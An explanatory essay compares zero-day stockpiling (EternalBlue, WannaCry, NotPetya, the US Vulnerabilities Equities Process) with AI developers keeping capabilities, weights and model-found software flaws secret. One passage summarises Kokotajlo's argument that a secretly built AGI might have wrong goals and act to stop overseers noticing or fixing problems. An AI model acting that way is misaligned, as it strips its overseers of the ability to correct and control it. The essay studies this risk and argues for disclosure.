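# Zero-day stockpiling and disclosure as an analogy for hidden AI capabilities

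## Undisclosed software flaws and undisclosed AI capabilities

Zero-day stockpiling is the practice of finding software flaws and keeping them secret, usually to break into computers with them later. Intelligence agencies, criminals and private firms that sell to governments all do it. A zero-day is a flaw, or vulnerability, that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to work on a fix. Some writers still call a flaw a zero-day after the maker learns of it, until a fix is released. Security researchers, software companies and governments have argued since the 1980s about when someone who finds a flaw should tell the maker.

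AI developers' secrets now include models that the public cannot use, unpublished methods for training them, and long lists of flaws that the models have found in other people's software. Some writers reason about these secrets by direct analogy with undisclosed software flaws. For example, a paper from Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, uses the customs for reporting software flaws as the pattern for deciding who should get early access to powerful AI models. How far the analogy holds depends on how each kind of secret works, and software flaws have a much longer record.

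### The life of a flaw

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, and a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. Only some bugs are vulnerabilities, which let someone make the software do what its owner did not intend. Fewer still lead to a working exploit, the code or method that uses the vulnerability.

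One vulnerability remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. In 1998, its developers added a feature to its handling of internet traffic. When two computers exchange data, the sender numbers the bytes, and the new feature let the receiver report which ranges had arrived so that the sender had to resend only the gaps. OpenBSD kept a list of those gaps. The code checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start, so an attacker could send a starting number about two billion away from any real one. At that distance, the subtraction OpenBSD used to compare two numbers overflowed and gave the wrong sign, and two contradictory conditions both tested as true. The system then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash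 it remotely and repeatedly.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) made the flaw public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview search the OpenBSD code about a thousand times, at a total cost of under $20,000. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders and withheld it from the public. OpenBSD's developers have since patched the flaw.

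Someone who finds a software flaw can report it or, if they have other aims, keep it secret, and the debate is about that choice. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes what happens when the finder reports it. The finder tells the maker directly, through a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders for valid reports, or through a coordinating body, and commonly allows a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing any details. The flaw gets a number in a shared international register, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, and the maker usually releases the patch and a public notice together. Disclosure therefore normally happens twice, first privately to the maker and then to the public.

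Someone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret builds an exploit for it. This took a median of 22 days in the collection of more than 200 exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied. The exploit then joins a stockpile, where it may remain usable for a long time. Some flaws disappear when a programmer rewrites the code for unrelated reasons, without ever learning that it had a security hole. Others are never patched because the maker has stopped maintaining the product.

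How a flaw is used before it is disclosed is hard to observe. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, took flaws that had become public, identified the malicious files that exploit them, and searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's antivirus products for any of those files that had appeared before the flaw was public. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited before their disclosure between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously known that 11 of them were exploited before disclosure. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 flaws were each used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Users of secret flaws mostly seem to use them sparingly, on few targets. However, the method can only detect flaws that were eventually exposed, so the count leaves out any that stayed secret.

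### After the patch

A patch protects a machine only after someone installs it. React2Shell shows what can happen after a patch is released. This flaw in React Server Components, a toolkit for building websites, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* records scanning and attempted attacks within hours of the flaw becoming public on 3 December 2025. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by Japan's computer emergency team, JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several attackers used the flaw within a short time and caused several incidents at once. According to ThaiCERT's *React2Shell Vulnerability Crisis Escalates* (2025), by 12 December monitors had counted more than 165,000 internet addresses at risk, and over half of the exposed systems still lacked the patch.

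Disclosure helps attackers as well as owners. Once a flaw is public, attackers who hadn't found it themselves can read where it is and look for machines that haven't been fixed. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks using the 18 flaws they studied rose by up to five orders of magnitude after disclosure. Owners are often very slow to fix flaws. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarises Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. Some copies are never fixed. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) expected unpatched versions of Log4j, a logging tool built into thousands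 of other programs, to remain in use for years, "perhaps a decade or longer".

In Mosk's data on flaws published since January 2024, attackers are known to have exploited only about 1 percent within two months. But for the flaws that attackers do want, the patch often comes too late even for owners who install it promptly. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploitation at an estimated seven days before the patch is released.

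A secret flaw is useful to its holder only while other people's machines still contain it. The holder cannot choose which people stay exposed, because the same software runs on the target's computers and in the local hospital. If the holder tells the maker, both can install the patch, and the exploit stops working on each machine where somebody does. An intelligence agency might manage to protect its own machines quietly, but it cannot protect its country's companies and citizens on any scale without giving the secret away. While it keeps the secret, everybody else who runs the program stays exposed, including the people the agency is supposed to defend.

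### What an AI developer can hide

An AI developer can hide four different things, and it can disclose one of them while keeping the rest.

An AI developer can hide the fact that a capability exists. Developers typically test a new model for months before release, and outsiders may not know what it can do during that time. A developer stockpiles a capability in this sense when it uses the model internally and says nothing about it. It can disclose the capability by telling someone what the model can do, without letting anyone use it. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2025. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) recounts that the public knew both that the company had a model able to win a gold medal at the leading mathematics contest and that they would have to wait months for it.

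Developers can make disclosures of this kind to the public or to a few officials. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of what developers should disclose about the models they use internally. It includes scores on a few public tests of AI research skill, the share of the company's computing used to run these models, and any sudden advance in a field like cyber-offence. Developers would publish summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators, or to outside auditors under confidentiality agreements. Developers covered by California's SB 53 must already submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a developer has used its model. Neither specifies what information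 about internal use a developer should disclose or make public. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that openness has a drawback, since a rival who learns that a company has shifted its computing towards internal research may feel compelled to do the same.

Some AI researchers expect more of this secrecy. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Twenty answers are weak evidence about what companies will do, but the interviewees suggested a plausible motive. A company that keeps such a model internal can speed up its own research without speeding up anyone else's.

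The second thing a developer can hide is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying for its training, the cost of which AI Frontiers put at close to $1 billion for the leading models of 2025. Stockpiling weights means keeping every copy on machines the developer controls, which a company can do while selling use of the model to millions of customers. Disclosing them means letting anyone download them, and the developer of such an open-weight model cannot recall the copies. In a restricted release, chosen users may run the model before the public or instead of it, but the weights normally stay under the developer's control. Even without the weights, a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. One of the interviewed researchers expected companies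 to hold back their best models partly for this reason, and to sell cheaper ones that they had distilled themselves.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models stronger. A developer stockpiles them simply by not publishing them, and can disclose them in a paper or code. They are the most portable of the four, since an employee can take them to a new job in their head. There is little public evidence about them, but AI Frontiers mentions one relevant case, in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design their models.

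Finally, a developer can hold the findings that a model produces. If those findings are unpatched flaws in other people's software, the developer literally has a stockpile of zero-days. According to a public dashboard by Anthropic (2026), the company's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software within a year, as of 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of patches for 629. Roughly 28,000 candidates had gone neither to a reviewer nor to a maintainer. Nobody knows how many of those are real, and the 94 percent is a poor guide because Anthropic sends what look like the most serious flaws for review first.

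Anthropic's list of flaws is long because people check and repair flaws more slowly than the models find them. The company does not keep the list to attack anyone, but a thief could still use it that way. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders check later that the company had the details when it said it did.

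### How a secret gets out

These kinds of secret can get out in three ways. The holder may reveal or release them, someone may steal them, or others may discover them independently.

Accidents sometimes reveal what holders keep secret. Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that an accidental data leak had exposed the existence of the model that Anthropic announced twelve days later as Mythos Preview. In July 2025, according to AI Frontiers, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of the AI company xAI. The first leak revealed that a capability existed, while the second made it possible to use models that xAI had kept internal.

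A stolen exploit is ready to use in an attack. Stolen weights likewise give the thief a complete, working model, though the thief still needs the computers to run it.

Independent discovery differs from both because security measures can't prevent it and the first holder may never learn of it. For software flaws, it is usually called rediscovery. Bilge and Dumitras note that it is generally impossible to establish when attackers found a flaw, or whether they found it before the maker did. The AI counterpart is catch-up time, the time between one developer reaching a capability and others reaching it. The match is loose, because two people who find the same flaw have the same thing, whereas a second developer who catches up has the same ability but different weights and perhaps different methods. The two cases are connected when a developer holds a list of flaws that its model found. A rival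 with a comparable model could run it over the same public code and probably rebuild much of that list, so the list can stay secret only about as long as the developer's lead in capability lasts.

### The question and the main views

A stock of undisclosed software flaws or AI capabilities can grow for years without hurting anyone. People disagree about when it leads to sudden harm and whether the history of software flaws is a useful guide to AI. Opponents of stockpiling argue that holders should disclose their secrets because secrets escape. They cite EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency kept until it leaked and attackers used it to build the WannaCry worm of 2017. Supporters of the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the government decides whether to keep or disclose newly found flaws, think some secrets are worth the risk if officials weigh each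 one. Advocates of restricted release, including Carlini and colleagues, would let defenders use a dangerous capability first, so that they can repair what it exposes before others have it. Critics of the comparison object that telling a software maker about a flaw leads to a patch that removes it, but telling the world about an AI capability does not remove the capability.

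## The case against stockpiling: EternalBlue and WannaCry

Most arguments against stockpiling rely on the case of EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used in secret for years before somebody stole it. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread, and locked hundreds of thousands of computers around the world, including many in English hospitals. About six weeks later a more destructive program, NotPetya, used it too.

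### From secret tool to public download

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers on a network. An attacker could use it to run code on another machine without a password and without anyone there opening or clicking on anything. In *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier dates the flaw's discovery to sometime before 2014 and cites a Washington Post report that the NSA used the tool for more than five years.

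People at the NSA knew EternalBlue was dangerous. For the Post's May 2017 report, Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg spoke to former NSA employees on condition of anonymity. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* quotes a passage from the report in which people who used EternalBlue marvelled at its power and at the havoc it could cause if it got loose. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft, but others regarded disclosure as disarmament, and the NSA kept the exploit. A former employee described the intelligence it could bring in as "unreal".

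In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA exploits for Cisco's network equipment. Schneier describes the group as having links to Russia, while the Reuters report in Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) treats its identity as unknown. The Shadow Brokers knew the agency well. When security expert Jake Williams wrote about them on his company's blog, they replied on Twitter that he had once belonged to the NSA's hacking group. He had, but according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, he had never disclosed it publicly.

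In January 2017, the Shadow Brokers published a list of the tools they held. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw at some point after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch, MS17-010, on 14 March. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) points out that Microsoft thanked many people for finding the other flaws it fixed that month but named nobody for this one. A spokesperson said the company may leave out a name for several reasons, such as a finder's request not to be named.

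A month later, on 14 April, the Shadow Brokers released a large set of tools for attacking Microsoft products, including EternalBlue. CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) confirms the date. Microsoft replied in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that it had already patched most of the flaws. From then on anyone could download a working copy of EternalBlue, though owners of supported versions of Windows could install the patch that stopped it.

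### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to restore them. It was also a worm, so it copied itself from machine to machine without anyone directing it. It struck on Friday 12 May 2017, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. Three days later Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Sean Spicer* (2017) that it had hit more than 300,000 machines in about 150 countries. Victims had paid less than $70,000 in ransoms, and he knew of no payment that had led to any data being recovered.

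The best-documented damage was to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), written for the British Parliament, found that WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. It locked staff at 34 trusts out of their devices. The other 46 reported no infection but lost services, in many cases because they had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution. Staff went back to pen and paper. The worm also infected 595 general practices and 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment.

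Five trusts had to send emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of about 19,494. At least 139 patients with an urgent referral for possible cancer had it cancelled. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, and nobody calculated what the disruption cost. The auditors' figures are hard to reconcile with what Bossert told reporters on 15 May, on the word of his British counterpart, that the effect on patient care was extremely minimal.

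The attack could easily have been worse. Before locking a machine, WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address that evening. Of the 34 trusts whose staff lost access to devices, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, and NHS England believes this was because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day. In December, in the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017), Bossert blamed the North Korean government for the attack. He conceded that the defenders had to some degree been lucky and said, "Next time, we're not going to get so lucky."

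### NotPetya

Three days after WannaCry, a strategist at the security firm Fortinet told Reuters that the attack was probably the worst that would come of the tools the Shadow Brokers had published. NotPetya appeared on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. It spread from the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm to companies worldwide, and the data it encrypted was left useless. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* of February 2018 attributed NotPetya to the Russian military and called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history".

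The White House's statement put the damage at billions of dollars, without a more specific figure. The most often repeated figure, more than $10 billion, is a White House assessment that Bossert confirmed to the magazine WIRED, as quoted in Xanni (2018). It is an official estimate, not a sum of audited losses. Some company figures support an estimate of that size. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), and the drug company Merck put its loss at about $870 million. Axios also cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine.

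It is unclear how much of this damage the NSA is responsible for. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018) attributes NotPetya's spread to the Windows flaw that the leak had made public. Richard Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director from 2014 to April 2017, writes in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* (2017) that the main damage came from stolen login credentials instead. NotPetya used both methods. The exploit got it into unpatched machines, and the passwords it found there could open patched ones. Ledgett was defending his own agency, but his point is fair. NotPetya would still have had a way to spread without EternalBlue, which makes it a less clear example than WannaCry even though it cost more.

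### How one exploit reached so many machines

The NSA used EternalBlue for years without any known mass outbreak. In April 2017, others became able to use it too, and several ordinary facts about computers then led to a mass outbreak, even though the flaw itself had not become more dangerous.

Nearly everyone the worm could reach ran Windows. More than 90 percent of NHS devices used Windows 7, and all the infected trusts had the same flaw. An attacker who can break into one such machine can break into the rest, whether they are in a hospital, a shipping office or a ministry.

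The attackers also started from a finished tool. They had to add the part that encrypts files and demands money, and Bossert described the result as cobbled together from several sources, but they could download the difficult part. A month before the leak, Microsoft's patch had shown skilled attackers where the flaw was, and some of them could presumably have written their own exploit. The leak gave them one that the NSA had already relied on for years, and made it available to people who could not have written their own.

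Because WannaCry was a worm, the number of victims did not depend on how many targets its makers chose or how hard they worked. Bossert at first told reporters that phishing emails had delivered it. NHS Digital, which looks after the health service's central computer systems, later said that it had spread over the internet and the network connecting NHS sites, not through the NHS email system. Staff therefore could not have stopped it by avoiding suspicious attachments. According to the National Audit Office, organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst affected, since the flaw was in the feature those networks use to share files.

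Too few machines had the patch. NHS Digital had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install it, but could not order them to, and the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, two days into the national emergency, 44 percent of general practices had applied the necessary patches.

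Hospitals could do little about some causes of the delay. About 5 percent of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer patched, and this included medical devices such as MRI scanners that only the supplier could update. But most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Ledgett's essay describes WannaCry as an attack on the obsolete Windows XP, which is wrong for the NHS, the victim with the best evidence.

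Owners probably also did not understand how urgent this patch was. An official at the Department of Homeland Security told Reuters that the department had begun an "aggressive awareness campaign" soon after the patch came out. But in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, Goodin infers from the Post's reporting that the NSA officials who warned Microsoft failed to convey publicly how severe the flaw was. To warn owners fully, they would have had to disclose that a thief held a proven NSA exploit for it. Organisations receive many patch notices, and little in this one showed that it was different.

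### The argument from shared software

Schneier bases his case against stockpiling on the fact that a government's targets and its own citizens run the same programs, so the NSA cannot both spy through a flaw in Windows and have Microsoft repair it. He quotes Jack Goldsmith, a former US assistant attorney general, as saying that every offensive weapon is also a potential chink in one's own defence. Many of the computers that America's national security and critical infrastructure depend on had the flaw that EternalBlue used, and the NSA left them vulnerable for more than five years.

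This might be tolerable if nobody else could learn of the flaw. Schneier doubts that a government can count on that, because others may find the same flaw independently and because thieves had recently taken tools from both the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency. His conclusion is milder than his title. He would let the government keep a flaw for six months, and appeal for six more in exceptional cases, while its spies relied on a continuing supply of new flaws. If that rule had applied to EternalBlue, Microsoft would have learned of the flaw by around 2013.

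Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, went further in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), published two days after WannaCry struck. He compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted an international agreement, a "Digital Geneva Convention", that would require governments to report flaws to software makers rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them. This would rule out Schneier's six months. Microsoft had written the faulty code, so it had an obvious interest in directing attention to the NSA, and Schneier gives the company a small share of the blame. But Smith also concluded that software makers must make patching as easy as they can and that customers must then install the patches, according to KAXE's *Microsoft President Urges Nuclear-Like Limits On Cyberweapons* (2017).

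WannaCry does not settle a difficulty in Schneier's reasoning. He relies on flaws being plentiful, so that an agency can do without each one after a few months. But if flaws are plentiful, repairing one does less for defence, because an attacker can move on to another. *Schneier on Hoarding v. Patching Vulnerabilities* (Goldsmith, 2014) quotes an earlier essay in which Schneier says that if flaws are sparse, every one that somebody finds and fixes improves security. The case for repairing them is harder to make if they are plentiful. One answer is that flaws differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. Few let an attacker into as many machines as the one EternalBlue exploited, with no password and no mistake by the user, and removing such a flaw improves security a lot even if thousands of lesser ones remain. According to Reuters, criminals were reusing and selling other tools from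 the same leak in May 2017, and these seemed to do less damage.

The claim that keeping a flaw secret exposes one's own side also needs qualifying, because WannaCry did comparatively little harm in the United States. Bossert reported on 15 May that it had affected no federal systems, and he later said that it had hit Russia, China and parts of Britain badly. A government that cared only about its own computers might not have much regretted keeping EternalBlue secret. WannaCry harmed an ally's hospitals, and NotPetya then harmed Ukraine and large companies, including American ones. Schneier's argument is strongest when those who decide to keep a flaw secret care about the people it puts at risk.

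### The government's reply

In May 2017 Bossert would not say whether the exploit had come from the NSA. He told reporters that "culpable parties," not the agency, had built the tool for holding data to ransom, and that the United States was probably more careful than any other country with the flaws it knew about. When a reporter asked him in December how much the government, and the NSA in particular, was to blame, he answered, "No, not at all," and said North Korea had made the weapon and used it recklessly. He also said that the government told vendors about nearly 90 percent of the flaws it found, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and that it needed to protect the rest better.

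If better protection could have stopped the leak, as that last remark suggests, the agency that failed to provide it shares some responsibility for the result, whatever North Korea deserves. The 90 percent figure is also a weak defense because it counts all flaws alike. A government could disclose 99 minor ones and keep EternalBlue. When another reporter asked whether this flaw had been among the 10 percent, Bossert replied that it existed before the administration took office.

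Ledgett gave a fuller defence that August. He wrote that American forces use such exploits every day to protect troops in war zones and break up terrorist plots, so giving them up would lead to deaths. He also argued that no other country would follow the example, and that allies might stop trusting the United States with their own secrets. He answered Smith's missile analogy with his own version, in which the software industry built the warhead by writing the flaw, customers built the rocket motor by failing to patch, and the ransomware was the guidance system.

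*Rick Ledgett's Straw Malware*, a post on the blog emptywheel, accused Ledgett of attacking a position nobody held, namely that the government should disclose every flaw it has. Schneier doesn't hold that position, since he would allow a delay, but Smith's proposal comes very close to it. Ledgett's points about other countries and about intelligence are also serious, and the story of EternalBlue doesn't refute them. A leak shows the harm that keeping a secret can do, but outsiders have no way to count the plots that the secret may have helped to stop.

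Ledgett also made a much weaker claim, that the attackers would have used other flaws if they had not known of these. The NSA held on to EternalBlue for years because it was exceptionally good. If a few North Korean programmers could easily have replaced it, the NSA could presumably have replaced it too, and would have lost little by telling Microsoft.

### A flaw that already had a patch

When WannaCry struck, the flaw that EternalBlue exploited was no longer a zero-day. Microsoft had known about it since at least March, and every infected NHS organisation was running either unpatched Windows or a version too old to get a patch. Both supporters and opponents of stockpiling use this fact in their arguments.

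The government's defenders argue that secrecy did not cause the damage, because most owners of the infected machines had had two months to install a patch. Security experts told Reuters that the NSA had acted responsibly by informing Microsoft before the leak, and that the Shadow Brokers and the users who had failed to patch were more directly to blame. The Cipher Brief carried a broader argument that owners leave published flaws unrepaired for as long as a decade, so disclosing one more does little for people who won't install the patch without help.

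Critics reply that the patch came years late. Microsoft could not fix the flaw until it knew about it, and it found out only because the NSA had lost the tool. Schneier grants that the warning prevented a true disaster, since without it the Shadow Brokers would have published an exploit that worked on every copy of Windows with the flaw. But the warning came because the Shadow Brokers advertised what they had, and a thief who kept quiet would have given the NSA no reason to call Microsoft. The Post asked what would have happened if the leak had come in 2014, or before any patch was ready.

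The disagreement is about what earlier disclosure would have changed. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, when Microsoft still supported Windows XP, the scanners and old computers that had no patch in May 2017 could have had one. Hospitals would have had about five years to install it instead of 59 days, and every machine they bought in the meantime would have come with the patch installed. Some owners would still have ignored it. Attackers would also have learned about the flaw from the patch in 2012, and somebody might have written a worm then, though they would have had to build the exploit themselves. Early disclosure would probably have made WannaCry much smaller. But the NSA would have lost five years of what its own people considered extraordinary intelligence, and nobody outside the government can say how valuable that was.

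Former officials disagreed in the same way. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Reuters that the NSA should be embarrassed by its leaks but that "hobbling the NSA won't make us any safer". Ari Schwartz, who had worked on technology security at President Obama's National Security Council, thought governments could no longer expect to keep flaws secret for long.

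### The argument against building powerful AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, made a related case about AI in his April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He guessed that the public typically learned of a new capability three to nine months after a leading company first had it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to hold the news back for longer, while they used the system to automate their research and build stronger systems. He thought they would fear a public backlash, faster competition, and perhaps that the government would shut them down.

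EternalBlue did harm because it leaked. Kokotajlo argues that a secret AGI project can do harm even without a leak, because secrecy limits how many people can look for mistakes. He thinks that only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued about it and concluded that it would not. He expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, but with less calculation and more guesswork, because AI has no equivalent of the physics that those scientists could rely on.

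Kokotajlo separates failures that leave a system willing to be corrected from those that lead it to stop people noticing or fixing the problem. He argues that a single failure of the second kind can be catastrophic once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access and permissions. He expects at least a few such failures in hurried and largely automated development. He thinks the most likely outcome is an AGI with the wrong goals that a small group of decision-makers believes to be safe. If they were right about its safety, they would have more power than anyone has ever had, and a society that had not known the system existed would have had no chance to prepare.

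Kokotajlo used to think the opposite, fearing that announcing each advance would make rivals race harder and cut corners on safety. By 2025 he had concluded that they were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out regardless of what the American public knew. He points out that the Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If that pattern repeats, secrecy will mostly keep information from the people who might have supervised the project.

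He proposes that companies post their internal systems' scores on a public leaderboard once they pass a set level, publish a written case for why those systems are safe, and let their own employees criticise it openly. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. He does not want developers to publish the weights. He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but in return he expects between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to go into studying the models and checking the safety case. He says he is not confident in the argument, and is even less confident in any particular set of policies.

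Each part of this argument has drawn objections. A comment on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* calls the prospect frightening but doubts that one developer could pull far ahead unnoticed, because that would require a sudden jump in a field the commenter expects to be very competitive. Kokotajlo's claim that rivals find out anyway is more convincing for a state with a large spy service than for a rival company. Charnock and colleagues favour more disclosure about internal models, but they worry about rival companies. A comment on a repost of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that openness would not spread power. The commenter says that somebody still has to choose the system's goals, that no method exists for letting all of humanity choose them, and that a government that learned what was happening might take control.

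EternalBlue gives Kokotajlo some support on conflicts of interest. The people who understood the exploit's danger were also those it was most useful to. Despite years of internal misgivings, the NSA did not, as far as the public record shows, tell Microsoft until the tool was gone. An AI company's staff would face a similar conflict. The case is less encouraging about preparation. English hospitals had a patch for 59 days and two official alerts telling them to install it, yet many were still not ready. Those alerts were far more specific than any advice the public could be given about a new AI system.

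## The case for keeping some secrets: the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American officials who defend keeping software flaws secret usually defend keeping only some of them. Since 2010 the US government has had a written procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding which of the flaws it finds to report to the software's maker and which to keep for spying, police work and military operations. An "equity" is an agency's stake in that decision. For example, the NSA might want to use a flaw to read a foreign ministry's email, while the Treasury worries about banks that run the same email server.

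### Why officials want to keep some flaws

The Trump administration published the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) six months after WannaCry. The charter accepts that disclosing a flaw is clearly in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases". For the remaining cases, it argues that using a flaw is sometimes the only way to understand a much bigger threat or to discover serious break-ins that are already under way.

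Suppose a foreign intelligence service has broken into several American power companies and directs the operation from a server it rents abroad. The companies may not notice. If the NSA can get into that server through a flaw in its software, it can learn which companies to warn. If it tells the software's maker about the flaw instead, the foreign operators can install the patch like any other user, and the NSA will lose its access.

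The officials also point out that the government did not create these flaws and cannot get rid of them all. Even if it immediately disclosed every flaw it knew about, software would still contain others, and other people would find and use some of them. This is a good reason not to expect disclosure alone to make software safe, but a weaker reason to keep secret a flaw as useful to attackers as the one EternalBlue exploited.

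Ledgett argues that other countries would not follow an American example. The charter does not rely on this argument, although it claims that the US process was for years the only known one of its kind among allies or adversaries. If Russia and China keep the flaws they find secret whatever Washington does, the United States loses a way of spying each time it discloses a flaw and gets no concession in return. But a patch also takes the flaw away from any rival who had already found it.

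### From a classified policy to a public charter

The government wrote the first version of the process in 2010 and kept it classified. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that agencies did not follow it for about the next three years. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told the newsletter that only the NSA was reviewing flaws in that period. Its reviews were internal and did not reach the National Security Council, where the president's advisers coordinate security policy. The NSA was probably using EternalBlue for part of that time.

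The public learned of the process in 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in a program that many websites use to encrypt their visitors' data. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied this, citing a government process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". Two years later the government released the 2010 charter in response to a lawsuit.

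The 2017 charter replaced the earlier version of the process and put the National Security Council in charge. It told officials to prioritise the public's interest in cybersecurity unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using a flaw. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, emphasised improved transparency and accountability, according to Security Today's *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency* (2017).

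### How a flaw goes through the process

A flaw qualifies for review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. Under the charter, "newly discovered" covers anything the government has found since 16 February 2010, when the first version took effect. Agencies may also submit older flaws. A flaw counts as publicly known once the product's maker is aware of it or anyone has published information about it. Badly configured devices and products with no security features do not qualify.

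The agency that found the flaw must report it to the VEP's secretariat, which the NSA runs, as soon as practicable. In its report, the agency describes the flaw, names the affected products, and recommends either disclosing it or "restricting" it, which means keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other participating agencies. Any agency that claims a stake then has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, experts from the agency that found the flaw have seven business days to reach agreement with the objecting agency.

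An Equities Review Board, which meets monthly or sooner if urgent, makes the decision. Its members come from the CIA, ODNI, the Office of Management and Budget, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The Defense Department's delegation includes the NSA and Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations. The board approves whatever the agencies have already agreed on. If they still disagree, it seeks consensus and then votes. An agency with a stake has five business days to contest the result, which takes the dispute to the National Security Council. If the board favoured disclosure, nobody tells the maker until the dispute is over.

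If the government decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it normally tells the maker, within seven business days when possible. The agency then follows up, and if the maker refuses to fix the flaw or is too slow, the government may take other steps to reduce the risk. If the government decides to keep the flaw secret, the board must reconsider every year until the flaw is disclosed, becomes public or otherwise stops being a danger. If an agency discovers that somebody is already using the flaw in attacks, discussions must begin by the next business day.

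For a disputed flaw, these periods add up to about four weeks if the board meets immediately, or about two months if the agencies have to wait for the next monthly meeting. An appeal takes longer. The charter does not stop an agency from using the flaw in the meantime.

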